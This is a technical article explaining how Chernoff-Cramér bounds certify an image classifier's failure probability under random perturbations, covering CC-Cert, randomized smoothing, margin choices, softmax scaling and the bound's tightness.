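# Certifying a classifier's failure probability under random perturbations with Chernoff-Cramér bounds

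## What is certified: the failure probability of one input under random perturbation

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, and even an accurate one can change its label after a change to the picture that wouldn't matter to a person, such as a tilt of a few degrees, stronger light, or grain from the camera sensor. Testing measures how often this happened in a set of trials, while certification aims for a mathematically justified limit that holds for a given classifier and image. When the change to the image is random, the limit is on the probability of failure. A standard tool for limiting small probabilities is the Chernoff-Cramér bound, which uses the average of an exponential of a random quantity to cap the chance that the quantity exceeds a threshold. The bound is useful only if the failure probability is clearly defined, and a good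 deal of confusion in this field starts with that definition.

### The failure probability

Let $f$ map an image $x$ to $K$ class probabilities, and let $h(x)$ be the most probable class. A perturbation is a map $T_\theta$ that turns $x$ into a changed image $T_\theta(x)$. The parameter $\theta$ sets the change, such as an angle for a rotation, an offset for brightness, or an array of numbers for pixel noise. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) write every image transformation in this form in *CC-Cert*, a method that estimates Chernoff-Cramér bounds from sampled perturbations.

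Now let $\theta$ be random. The law from which it comes is the perturbation distribution, and the failure probability of an image $x$ with correct label $c$ is

$$p = \mathbb{P}_{\theta}\big(h(T_\theta(x)) \neq c\big).$$

A certificate is a claim that $p \le \varepsilon$, where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest failure probability the user will accept. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, defines failure differently: the classifier fails when its label for the perturbed image differs from its label for the original image, rather than from the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier labels the original correctly, and there is little point in certifying an image it gets wrong.

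The running example is one small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, rotated by an angle drawn uniformly from [-10°, 10°]. Here $p$ is the total width of the angle ranges where the classifier fails, divided by 20°. If the classifier fails only between 9.5° and 10°, then $p = 0.5/20$, or 2.5%.

The failure probability $p$ describes one image, so a second photograph of the same dog has its own $p$ and its own angles at which the classifier fails. For a whole classifier, Pautov and colleagues report the share of test images that are labeled correctly and have a bound below $\varepsilon$. For an ordinarily trained network under rotations of up to 10°, that share was 71.0% at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, compared with a plain accuracy of 91.18%. So roughly a fifth of the images received no certificate, although the network presumably labels them correctly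 when upright. The network does fail too often on some of these images, but for others the bound may just be too loose to show that $p$ is below $\varepsilon$.

### Two probabilities in one certificate

Nobody can run a network at infinitely many angles, so many methods test a random sample, which can miss failures. If the classifier fails on 1% of angles, 100 random angles will include no failures with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A procedure that certified $p \le 10^{-4}$ after 100 draws with no failures would therefore falsely certify this image in more than a third of its runs.

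That 37% is a value of $\alpha$, the certificate's error rate, which is the probability over the random samples that the procedure certifies an input whose failure probability exceeds $\varepsilon$. The failure probability $p$ itself depends only on the classifier, the image and the perturbation distribution, not on the samples drawn. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) proves a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the misclassification probability that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, where $\delta$ corresponds to $\alpha$ here. In that theorem, the required number of samples grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ but only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

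With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-3}$, a correct certificate would read: "For an angle drawn uniformly from [-10°, 10°], the classifier mislabels this image with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If the true probability were higher, the procedure would certify the image in at most 1 run in 1,000."

The statement "We are 99.99% confident that the classifier is robust to rotations of up to 10°" is incorrect. The 99.99% is $1-\varepsilon$, a share of angles, whereas the confidence that the sampling supports is 99.9%. The statement also omits the distribution of the angle, and "robust to rotations of up to 10°" reads as a claim about every angle in the range.

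Some research papers also use "confidence" to describe $\varepsilon$ rather than $\alpha$. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a "confidence level of 99.99%", but this figure is $1-\varepsilon$. The method computes its bound from the network's weights and the noise law, without random sampling, so $\alpha$ is zero. Pautov and colleagues label a threshold of $10^{-10}$ "high confidence" and one of $10^{-4}$ a middle level, although a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the claim about the classifier stronger, not more certain. The symbols also vary between papers. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses $\alpha$ for the probability that the network's mean squared error under noise exceeds a limit, which is the role of $\varepsilon$ here.

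$\alpha$ bounds the probability that the procedure certifies an input with $p > \varepsilon$, not the share of issued certificates that are false. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1% and the procedure is run on 1,000 images that all have $p > \varepsilon$, it certifies at most one of them on average, but every certificate it issues is false.

### Random angles and chosen angles

Most research on robustness concerns the worst case. Zhao lists the usual questions as whether any harmful perturbation exists within a given size, how large a perturbation the classifier can always withstand, and which perturbation does the most damage. A single harmful perturbation can determine the answer to each of these questions.

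Suppose the failing angles for the image in the running example have total probability $10^{-6}$. On a range of 20°, that is a band 0.00002° wide. The certificate with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ is true, since the failure probability is 100 times smaller than $\varepsilon$, but an attacker who knows the band and can set the angle succeeds every time.

An attacker who only tries angles at random is much weaker, though repetition helps. In 10,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% for this image. The certificate alone allows a chance as high as 63%, which is the value at $p = 10^{-4}$.

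The two notions coincide when the failure probability is zero. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, equate this case with the classical notion of a verified network, and Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, do the same for their robustness measure at $\varepsilon = 0$. For any positive $\varepsilon$, a band like the one above can still exist.

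Sparse testing will not find such a band either. Pautov and colleagues compare their 71.0% with the 73.4% of images that the same network labels correctly at all of 20 preset angles. The two figures are close, which is some evidence that the probabilistic bound is not very loose. But the comparison is poor evidence about robustness to attackers, since 20 angles spread over 20° leave gaps of about a degree, and the paper leaves the worst case to future work.

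Webb and colleagues saw two problems with yes-or-no verification. If a counterexample is found, the verdict doesn't show how common counterexamples are, and if none exists, proving so takes too much computation for networks of practical size. For example, a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle will almost certainly be imperfect and too large to verify, but the manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. Since most applications tolerate some risk, Webb and colleagues argued that it is enough to show that the failure probability is below a threshold. They estimated that probability with multilevel splitting, a sampling technique for rare events, but Anderson and Sojoudi point out that the estimate came without a formal guarantee. In the same year as Webb and colleagues' paper, Weng and colleagues derived a guaranteed bound from existing worst-case analyses,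 but they had to assume Gaussian noise or independent bounded noise. Anderson and Sojoudi thought that building on worst-case analyses made the bound needlessly loose. In 2020 they used sampled outputs instead, which let them treat any network and any noise distribution. CC-Cert, which followed in 2021, covers rotations, blurs and other changes that keep an image's meaning, and its bound depends on how far the class probabilities move instead of how often the label flips.

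The usual name today is probabilistic robustness, which normally means $1-p$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) restates the 2018 integral of Webb and colleagues as "probabilistic vulnerability" and defines probabilistic robustness as its complement. The name can still mislead because, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), it is often unclear which quantity is random, and one reading concerns the probability that a randomly drawn image and label pass a worst-case check. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives a guarantee over images drawn from a data distribution. Such a certificate can be sound without determining $p$ for a particular image.

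### Why randomized smoothing certifies something else

Randomized smoothing also perturbs an image at random many times and also ends in a certificate, so it is easy to take for the same thing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier $h$ and build a new classifier $g$. On an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $h$ returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ falls on every pixel. If $h$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then the label from $g$ stays the same under every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

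$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. No perturbation within that radius changes the prediction of $g$, even though the base classifier fails on up to 10% of the noisy copies. That failure rate is far too high for a user who needs $p \le 10^{-4}$. The worst-case guarantee covers only $g$, so a user who deploys $h$ does not get it.

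Each prediction from $g$ takes many runs of the base network, which Pautov and colleagues give as a reason for certifying the original model directly. Smoothing has its own version of $\alpha$, because no one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, so their certificate holds with a high probability that the user sets.

### What the perturbation distribution commits the user to

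Pautov and colleagues give the range of angles for each transformation but not the distribution over that range, and $p$ depends on both. For an image that fails only beyond 9° in either direction, $p$ is 10% if the angle is uniform on [-10°, 10°] and about 0.18% if it follows a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 3°, truncated at the same limits. For an image that fails only between 2° and 3°, $p$ is higher under the Gaussian (9.4%) than under the uniform distribution (5%), so neither distribution is the cautious choice for all images.

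Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured how much the choice of noise distribution can matter for images. They let each pixel value change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested a standard network, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 images that it labels correctly without noise. The network kept the right label with an average probability of 97.21% under uniform noise and 95.28% under Gaussian noise. They then trained a second model to find a more harmful noise distribution, which lowered the average to 76.29%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that choose the perturbation, the network kept the right label on 0% of the images.

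They argue that users rarely know the true law and should therefore evaluate under a pessimistic one. That seems right, but a search for a bad law may not find the worst one. Laws that may depend on the image include all those that ignore it, so the worst of them must be at least as harmful as the worst independent law. But in the experiments the network scored higher under the learned image-dependent law (84.17%) than under the learned independent one (73.25%). The search evidently missed the worst image-dependent law, so its result is better treated as a harsher test than as a lower bound on the score.

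Independence between pixels is another strong assumption. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. Shifting them all by the same small amount moves their sum by 3,072 times that amount, while shifting each up or down at random typically moves the sum by only about 55 times that amount (the square root of 3,072). A network can withstand independent noise and still fail when the lighting changes. Noise in real sensors often violates the assumption too. For example, Wang and colleagues mention noise that grows in the darker regions of an image.

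Certifying an image against two perturbations separately does not certify it against their combination, because a rotation and a brightness change may each be harmless alone but harmful together. In the CC-Cert experiments at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the ordinarily trained network had 71.0% of images certified for rotation and 55.2% for brightness, but 21.8% for the two in succession. The share was 69.6% for contrast alone and zero for contrast and brightness together. No test image passed the check on the preset grid of combined changes either, so the bound did not cause the zero. For a combination, the user has to specify a joint distribution and, where it matters, the order of the steps.

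In deployment, the angles may follow a different distribution from the sampled one. Blohm and colleagues extend their guarantee to a shifted data distribution using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The same reasoning applies to angles. If the distance between the sampled and deployed distributions is $\Lambda$, the failure probability in deployment is at most $\varepsilon + \Lambda$. For example, if the camera mount actually allows ±10.5°, uniformly, then $\Lambda = 1/21$, and the guaranteed limit rises from 0.01% to about 4.8%, because the classifier might fail at every angle outside the certified range.

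A change of distribution within the range can weaken the guarantee far less. The truncated Gaussian above has a density at most 2.7 times that of the uniform distribution, so a uniform certificate at $10^{-4}$ implies a failure probability of at most $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ under the Gaussian. A user who is sure of the range but not the distribution can therefore sample uniformly, provided that the angles encountered in use do not cluster too sharply around a few values.

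## Turning misclassification into a tail event

A Chernoff-Cramér bound applies to a single random variable and a threshold. A classifier outputs $K$ numbers, and whether it fails depends on which is largest, so applying the bound requires reducing them to a single number. The choice of that number matters because a bound on the wrong event stays loose however many samples are used.

### The output discrepancy and the half-margin

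The CC-Cert method uses the largest change in any class probability. For an image $x$ and a random perturbation $T_\theta$, the output discrepancy is

$$Z = \max_k \big|f_k(x) - f_k(T_\theta(x))\big|.$$

The threshold is the half-margin $d$, half the gap between the two largest probabilities on the original image. $Z$ is random because $\theta$ is random, while $d$ is fixed for each image. If a three-class network outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the upright photograph, then $d = (0.70 - 0.20)/2 = 0.25$.

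Lemma 1 of Pautov and colleagues connects the two: if $Z < d$, the perturbed image gets the same label as the original. To prove it, let $c$ be the label of the original and $j$ any other class. Since no probability moves by as much as $d$, that of $c$ falls by less than $d$ and that of $j$ rises by less than $d$. Therefore

$$f_c(T_\theta(x)) - f_j(T_\theta(x)) > \big(f_c(x) - d\big) - \big(f_j(x) + d\big) = f_c(x) - f_j(x) - 2d \ge 0.$$

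The last step holds because every other class trails $c$ by at least $2d$, the gap between $c$ and the second-ranked class. So $c$ stays ahead of them all, which proves the lemma.

If the classifier labels the original correctly, every failure must then have $Z \ge d$, and so

$$p \le \mathbb{P}(Z \ge d).$$

The right-hand side is a tail probability, which is what a Chernoff-Cramér bound can limit.

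The bound limits the failure probability only if the classifier labels the original input correctly. If it gets the original wrong, $Z < d$ means that it keeps the wrong label, so a bound of $10^{-4}$ on $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ would show that it fails at least 99.99% of the time. The CC-Cert algorithm therefore returns both the bound and a flag for whether the original label was correct. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) reuses $Z$ and $d$ and includes correct classification as an assumption in the lemma.

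### What the reduction loses

The lemma's condition is sufficient for keeping the label but not necessary. Suppose a rotation changes the output from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.44, 0.36, 0.20). The top probability falls by 0.26, so $Z$ exceeds $d$ and the rotation counts against the certificate, even though the label stays the same. If the output had changed to (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) instead, the classifier would have failed, but $Z$ would still be 0.26, so $Z$ alone does not distinguish the two cases.

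Raising the threshold would not fix this. The output (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) is a tie with $Z$ exactly 0.25, so any threshold above $d$ would miss some failures.

The lost probability is the chance that $Z \ge d$ while the label stays correct, and it can be anything up to 1. For example, if every rotation in the range produced (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), $p$ would be 0 and $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ would be 1.

With many classes, $Z$ can far exceed $d$ without a failure. For example, if a classifier with ten classes originally outputs 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, then $d = 0.45$. A perturbation that lowers the top probability to 0.19 and raises each of the others to 0.09 gives $Z = 0.72$, but the correct class still leads by 0.10.

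$Z$ also does not depend on the direction of the change. An image with output (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) has $d = 0.05$. If a slight rotation makes the object clearer and changes the output to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), $Z$ is 0.15, which exceeds $d$, so the improvement counts against the certificate. With two classes this is the only source of loss, and it disappears when the original top probability is above 0.75, because a rise of size $d$ would take that probability above 1.

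It is hard to say how much counting harmless changes with $Z \ge d$ as failures raises the bound on real images. In the contrast experiment of Pautov and colleagues, the ordinarily trained network kept the correct label at all 20 preset strengths for 91.6% of the images, but only 69.6% had a bound below $10^{-4}$. When they rescaled the images instead, the two shares were 57.0% and 54.4%. Harmless changes presumably explain some of the 22-point gap for contrast. The rest could come from slack in the Chernoff bound, from the safety factor that CC-Cert adds for sampling error, or from failures between the preset strengths, and the published shares don't separate these causes.

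### The signed margin

A different choice of number avoids the loss altogether. Let $c$ be the correct class and define the signed margin as

$$m = f_c(T_\theta(x)) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(T_\theta(x)).$$

The classifier fails when $m$ is negative and succeeds when $m$ is positive. Only $m = 0$, a tie, is ambiguous, and the safe convention is to count it as a failure. For the output (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), $m$ is 0.08, so the classifier succeeds.

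Anderson and Sojoudi base their certificate on sampled margins, with a separate margin for each rival class equal to the correct class's score minus the rival's. The signed margin is the smallest of these. They analyse one rival at a time, and in their experiments on handwritten digits they picked the rival at random for each image. Such a certificate bounds the probability that one particular class outscores the correct one. To cover all nine rivals at a total tolerance of $10^{-4}$, a user could certify each at about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, but it is simpler to certify the signed margin once.

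The signed margin uses the true label, whereas $Z$ and $d$ are computed from the outputs alone. This difference matters little in practice, because CC-Cert also needs the true label to check the original prediction. If no label is available, the user can let $c$ be the predicted class on the original image, as Webb and colleagues do (with the sign reversed, so that failures are positive). The certificate then covers a change in the predicted class rather than an error, as does a certificate based on $Z$ without the check.

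The two quantities are closely related. If no probability moves by more than $Z$, then the gap between any two of them moves by at most $2Z$. The signed margin starts at $2d$ on a correctly labelled image, so

$$m \ge 2d - 2Z,$$

which is Lemma 1 in another form. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) has a similar inequality for a randomized classifier, with the total variation distance between the two output distributions in place of $Z$. The version with $Z$ is at least as sharp, because no single probability can change by more than the total variation distance.

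The inequality also settles which of the two gives the better Chernoff bound. Let $W = d - m/2$, which is half the amount by which the perturbation lowers the signed margin. Then $W \ge d$ exactly when $m \le 0$, and $W \le Z$ for every perturbation. The Chernoff bound on $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ is $e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ for a positive number $t$ that the user is free to choose. Replacing $Z$ with $W$ can only lower the expectation, so

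$$p \le \mathbb{P}(W \ge d) \le e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{tW}] \le e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}].$$

For probabilities, the signed margin never gives a worse bound than the output discrepancy. This also holds for averages over any set of sampled perturbations, because it holds for each perturbation separately.

Both $Z$ and $(1 - m)/2$ lie between 0 and 1, so boundedness is no reason to prefer $Z$ either. The threshold for $(1 - m)/2$ is 1/2. This variable is $W$ shifted by a constant, and the shift cancels in the Chernoff bound. CC-Cert's sampling theorem assumes a variable in $[0,1]$, which $(1 - m)/2$ satisfies, though the theorem's other conditions would need to be checked again.

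$Z$ is convenient because it is a distance between two outputs, so the triangle inequality applies to it. He and Chen use this when they prune a network (remove weights to make it smaller). They bound $Z$ by the sum of one part due to the change in the image and two parts due to random variation in which weights remain, and they train the network to reduce all three. One term in their training objective penalises a large ratio of $Z$ to $d$. In a test on only 100 face photographs, removing this term reduced the number of certified images from 74 to 66.

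### Probabilities or logits

Most classifiers first compute one unrestricted score per class, called a logit, and then convert the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the signed margin has the same sign whether it is computed from logits or probabilities. The size of the margin depends on this choice, and so does the Chernoff bound.

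Probabilities have a known range, but softmax compresses differences when the network is confident. In a two-class network, a logit gap of 10 gives a top probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 5 gives 0.9933. A perturbation that halves the gap from 10 to 5 moves the image halfway to misclassification in logits, but produces a $Z$ of only 0.007, against a threshold of almost 0.5. At gaps above about 17, a computer working in single precision rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so changes that keep the gap above that level have no effect on it.

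Logits show much better how close an input comes to the decision boundary, but they have no fixed range. A heavy tail in the logits could make the expectation in the Chernoff bound very large, or infinite if the noise is unbounded. A user who wants a guaranteed range has to derive one from the network or assume one.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, take the second route for language models that answer classification questions. They reformat the prompts or add typos, then use the logits to compute a signed margin, scaled as a distance from the decision boundary. They assume the perturbation shifts this margin by at most $b$ in either direction, and estimate the range from half of the perturbed prompts. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds a tail probability using only the variable's mean and range.

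The Hoeffding condition is of little use here. At a tolerance of 10%, it requires the original margin plus the mean shift to exceed about $2.15b$. The mean shift is at most $b$, so the original margin must exceed $1.15b$, and a margin that large already rules out failure for any shift within the assumed range. With reformatted prompts, the condition certified no examples for two of the three unmodified models and 3.9% on average for the third. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance, certified between 7.9% and 9.4%.

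Using probabilities does not avoid this problem. $Z$ has a range of length 1 and $d$ is at most 1/2, so Hoeffding's bound on $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ is never below $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%. A known range guarantees that $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ is finite, but a useful certificate must be based on its actual value.

Another difficulty with probabilities is that they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant $\beta$ before the softmax changes the probabilities, and therefore $Z$ and $d$. The order of the scores stays the same for every image and perturbation, so the predicted labels and the failure probability $p$ don't change. (Practitioners call $1/\beta$ the softmax temperature. It is unrelated to the $t$ in the Chernoff bound, which CC-Cert also calls a temperature.)

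With $\beta = 2$, the output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes roughly (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), and $d$ rises from 0.25 to 0.417. The perturbed output (0.44, 0.36, 0.20) becomes (0.533, 0.357, 0.110), and $Z$ rises from 0.26 to 0.374. $Z$ is now below $d$, so the rotation no longer counts against the certificate, although the classifier's decisions are unchanged.

As $\beta$ grows, the top probability approaches 1 for every image. In the limit, $d$ is 1/2, and $Z$ is 1 if the classifier fails and 0 otherwise. The reduction is then exact, since $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ equals $p$. However, sharpening the softmax in this way can make the Chernoff bound much worse. In the limit, the bound's smallest value over $t$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.002 for $p = 10^{-6}$. Before sharpening, a two-class network might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 at most angles and 0.49 at a set of failing angles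 with total probability $10^{-6}$. Then $d$ is 0.45, $Z$ is either 0 or 0.46, and the best Chernoff bound is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. This image meets a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ only before sharpening.

Sharpening is also dangerous when the expectation is estimated from samples. If the sample contains no failures, every sampled $Z$ is close to 0, and raising $t$ can make the estimated bound almost arbitrarily small, whatever the true $p$ is.

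The signed margin on probabilities has the same defect, but the signed margin on logits does not. Multiplying the logits by $\beta$ multiplies that margin by $\beta$, and dividing $t$ by $\beta$ restores the original bound, so the minimum over all positive $t$ is unchanged. The largest change in any single logit would be a poor substitute, because it can be large even when the same constant is added to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

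Ranking networks by the share of images that CC-Cert certifies is therefore risky. In the contrast experiment, Pautov and colleagues also tested a network they had trained on transformed images. It kept the correct label at all 20 preset strengths for 88.0% of images, against 91.6% for the ordinary network, yet more of its images had a bound below $10^{-4}$ (74.2% against 69.6%). The trained network may fail less often between the preset strengths. But this share can also differ between two networks that agree on the label of every image, because one has a sharper softmax.

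## The Chernoff-Cramér bound and its tightness when the distribution is known

The Chernoff-Cramér bound gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, the event $Z \ge d$, using the moment generating function $M(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. For a neural network, $M(t)$ is not known exactly, and estimating it from samples adds an error. But the bound is loose even when $M(t)$ is exact, and more samples cannot remove that looseness. Depending on the shape of the distribution of $Z$, the bound can be within a factor of three of the true probability or too large by a factor of tens of thousands.

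### From Markov's inequality to the bound

Markov's inequality concerns a random variable $Y$ that is never negative. For any positive $a$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{a}.$$

This holds because $Y$ is at least $a$ with probability $\mathbb{P}(Y \ge a)$ and at least 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb{E}[Y] \ge a\,\mathbb{P}(Y \ge a)$.

Now take $Y = e^{tZ}$ and $a = e^{td}$ for some positive number $t$, the temperature. The exponential is increasing, so $e^{tZ} \ge e^{td}$ exactly when $Z \ge d$, and

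$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) \le e^{-td} M(t).$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so the user can take whichever $t$ gives the smallest value:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) \le \inf_{t > 0} e^{-td} M(t) = e^{-I(d)}, \qquad I(d) = \sup_{t > 0}\big(td - \log M(t)\big).$$

The function $I$ is the rate function. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ requires $I(d)$ to be at least 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000.

Suppose that, for the photograph with $d = 0.25$, $Z$ is roughly Gaussian under random rotation, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.04. (It can't be exactly Gaussian, since $Z$ lies between 0 and 1.) Then $M(t) = \exp(0.10t + 0.0008t^2)$, and the bound at temperature $t$ is $\exp(-0.15t + 0.0008t^2)$. This is 0.0041 at $t = 50$ and 0.011 at $t = 150$. The minimum is at $t = 93.75$, where the bound is $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The true probability is $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$, so all three bounds are correct.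 A poor choice of $t$ makes the bound looser but never false, provided $M(t)$ is exact.

The bound is uninformative when $d$ is at or below the mean of $Z$. Since the exponential is convex, $M(t)$ is at least $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$, which is then at least $e^{td}$, so no temperature gives a value below 1. An image whose output moves by $d$ or more on average therefore gets no certificate, even if its label never changes. If the maximum of $Z$ is below $d$, the bound falls to 0 as $t$ grows, which matches the true probability that $Z$ reaches $d$.

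### The tilted distribution

There is a second way to see which $t$ is best. Give every outcome $z$ the extra weight $e^{tz}/M(t)$. These weights average to 1, so the result is again a probability distribution, in which large values of $Z$ are more common than before. It is called the tilted distribution. Write $\mathbb{E}_t$ for an average under it. Differentiating $\log M(t)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log M(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z e^{tZ}]}{M(t)} = \mathbb{E}_t[Z].$$

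The logarithm of the bound is $\log M(t) - td$, and its derivative is $\mathbb{E}_t[Z] - d$. The derivative is zero at the minimum, so the best $t$ is the one that moves the mean of the tilted distribution to $d$. The second derivative is the variance under the tilted distribution, which is positive unless $Z$ is constant, so the tilted mean strictly increases with $t$ and equals $d$ for at most one $t$. Such a $t$ exists if $d$ is strictly between the mean and the maximum of $Z$. In the Gaussian example, tilting leaves the standard deviation at 0.04 and moves the mean to $0.10 + 0.0016t$, which equals 0.25 at $t = 93.75$.

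Undoing the weights gives an exact expression for the probability:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) = e^{-td}M(t) \times \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{-t(Z-d)}\,\mathbf{1}\{Z \ge d\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{Z \ge d\}$ is 1 if $Z \ge d$ and 0 otherwise. The last factor is at most 1, which proves the bound again. It is also the ratio of the true probability to the bound, so it measures the looseness exactly. The factor is close to 1 only if the tilted distribution puts nearly all of its mass at $d$ or within a small fraction of $1/t$ above it. In the Gaussian example $1/t$ is about 0.011. Half of the tilted distribution lies below $d$ and contributes nothing, and much of the other half lies several multiples of 0.011 above $d$ and contributes little. The factor is 0.10.

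*A Reversion of the Chernoff Bound* (Theodosopoulos, 2005) uses tilting in the opposite direction to bound the tail probability from below, using only the moment generating function.

### Cramér, Chernoff and Rubin

The tilted distribution and its link to the best $t$ appear in Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), where he credits the Swedish actuary F. Esscher with a similar transformation in 1932. Cramér, who worked on insurance all his life, needed to know the size of the error when the normal distribution approximates the total of many independent claims. This error can be severe for very large totals.

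Herman Chernoff arrived at a result that overlaps with Cramér's, whose work he didn't know at the time, while looking for a way to compare statistical tests. In *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (Chernoff, 1952), he used the fact that the tail probability of a sum of $n$ independent observations behaves roughly like $m^n$, where $m$ is the minimum of a moment generating function. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (Bather, 1996), he credited the short proof from Markov's inequality to his colleague Herman Rubin, who had shown him how to simplify that part of the derivation. He said the bound "is certainly Rubin's". Chernoff had acknowledged Rubin's help in a technical report but left it out of the published paper because the step seemed trivial, and he later regretted the omission.

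### Where the bound is fairly tight

For a Gaussian $Z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $s = (d - \mu)/\sigma$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. The bound is smallest at temperature $s/\sigma$, where it equals $e^{-s^2/2}$. When the true tail probability is $10^{-3}$, the bound is $8.4 \times 10^{-3}$. For $10^{-4}$ it is $9.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and for $10^{-6}$ it is $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The bound is too large by a factor of about $s\sqrt{2\pi}$, which grows very slowly as the event gets rarer and is only 16 at a true probability of $10^{-10}$.

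A factor of ten in the tail probability makes only a modest difference to the required threshold, because Gaussian tails fall so quickly. The threshold must lie 3.72 standard deviations above the mean for the true tail to be $10^{-4}$, and 4.29 for the bound to be $10^{-4}$. Certifying with the bound therefore requires a distance about 15% greater than necessary, and the images that lose their certificates are those with true tails between about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$.

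Gaps of this size also occur for non-Gaussian distributions. *moment v chernoff* (2018), a worked solution to a textbook exercise, has an example whose numbers match a Poisson count with mean 100. The probability that the count exceeds its mean by more than 20 is 0.023, and the Chernoff-Cramér bound on this probability is 0.153.

The bound is tighter still for some distributions. Suppose that $Z$ grows in proportion to the size of the rotation, from 0 for the upright photograph to a maximum $c$ at 10° in either direction. With a uniform angle, $Z$ is then uniform on $[0, c]$, and $M(t) = (e^{tc} - 1)/(tc)$. If $d$ lies just below $c$, the true tail is $1 - d/c$. The best temperature is close to $1/(c - d)$, which gives a bound of about $e$ times the true tail, or $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for a true tail of $10^{-4}$. The bound is tight here because no outcome lies far above the threshold. However,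 for that tail and $d = 0.25$, the temperature needed is around 40,000, and estimating $M(t)$ from samples at such a large value is a separate problem.

### Rare, large jumps

In the limit of a very sharp softmax, $d$ is 1/2 and $Z$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The moment generating function is then $1 - q + qe^t$, so the bound at temperature $t$ is

$$(1-q)\,e^{-t/2} + q\,e^{t/2}.$$

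The minimum occurs where the two terms are equal, at $e^t = (1-q)/q$, and its value is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, as in the discussion of sharpening. For a true probability of $10^{-4}$, the bound is 0.02. To get a bound of $10^{-4}$, the true probability would have to be about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, 40,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

The bound is loose because it counts each outcome as $e^{t(Z-d)}$, whereas the true probability counts each failure as 1 and each success as 0. At the best temperature $t$ for $q = 10^{-4}$, a failure counts as 100 and a success as 0.01. The failures contribute $10^{-4} \times 100 = 0.01$ to the bound, and the successes contribute another 0.01. Raising $t$ would increase the failures' contribution and reduce the successes', while lowering it would do the reverse. This problem does not arise for a Gaussian $Z$ because most of its failures lie only slightly above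 $d$, where the exponential is still moderate.

What matters is how far $Z$ jumps relative to the threshold. If $Z$ is $b$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $r = d/b$, the bound is

$$\left(\frac{q}{r}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-r}\right)^{1-r}.$$

For small $q$, the bound is roughly $q^r$ times a factor between 1 and 2. When the jump barely clears the threshold, $r$ is close to 1 and the bound is nearly exact. The bound loosens to the order of $\sqrt{q}$ when the jump is twice the threshold, and to the order of $q^{1/4}$ when it is four times the threshold.

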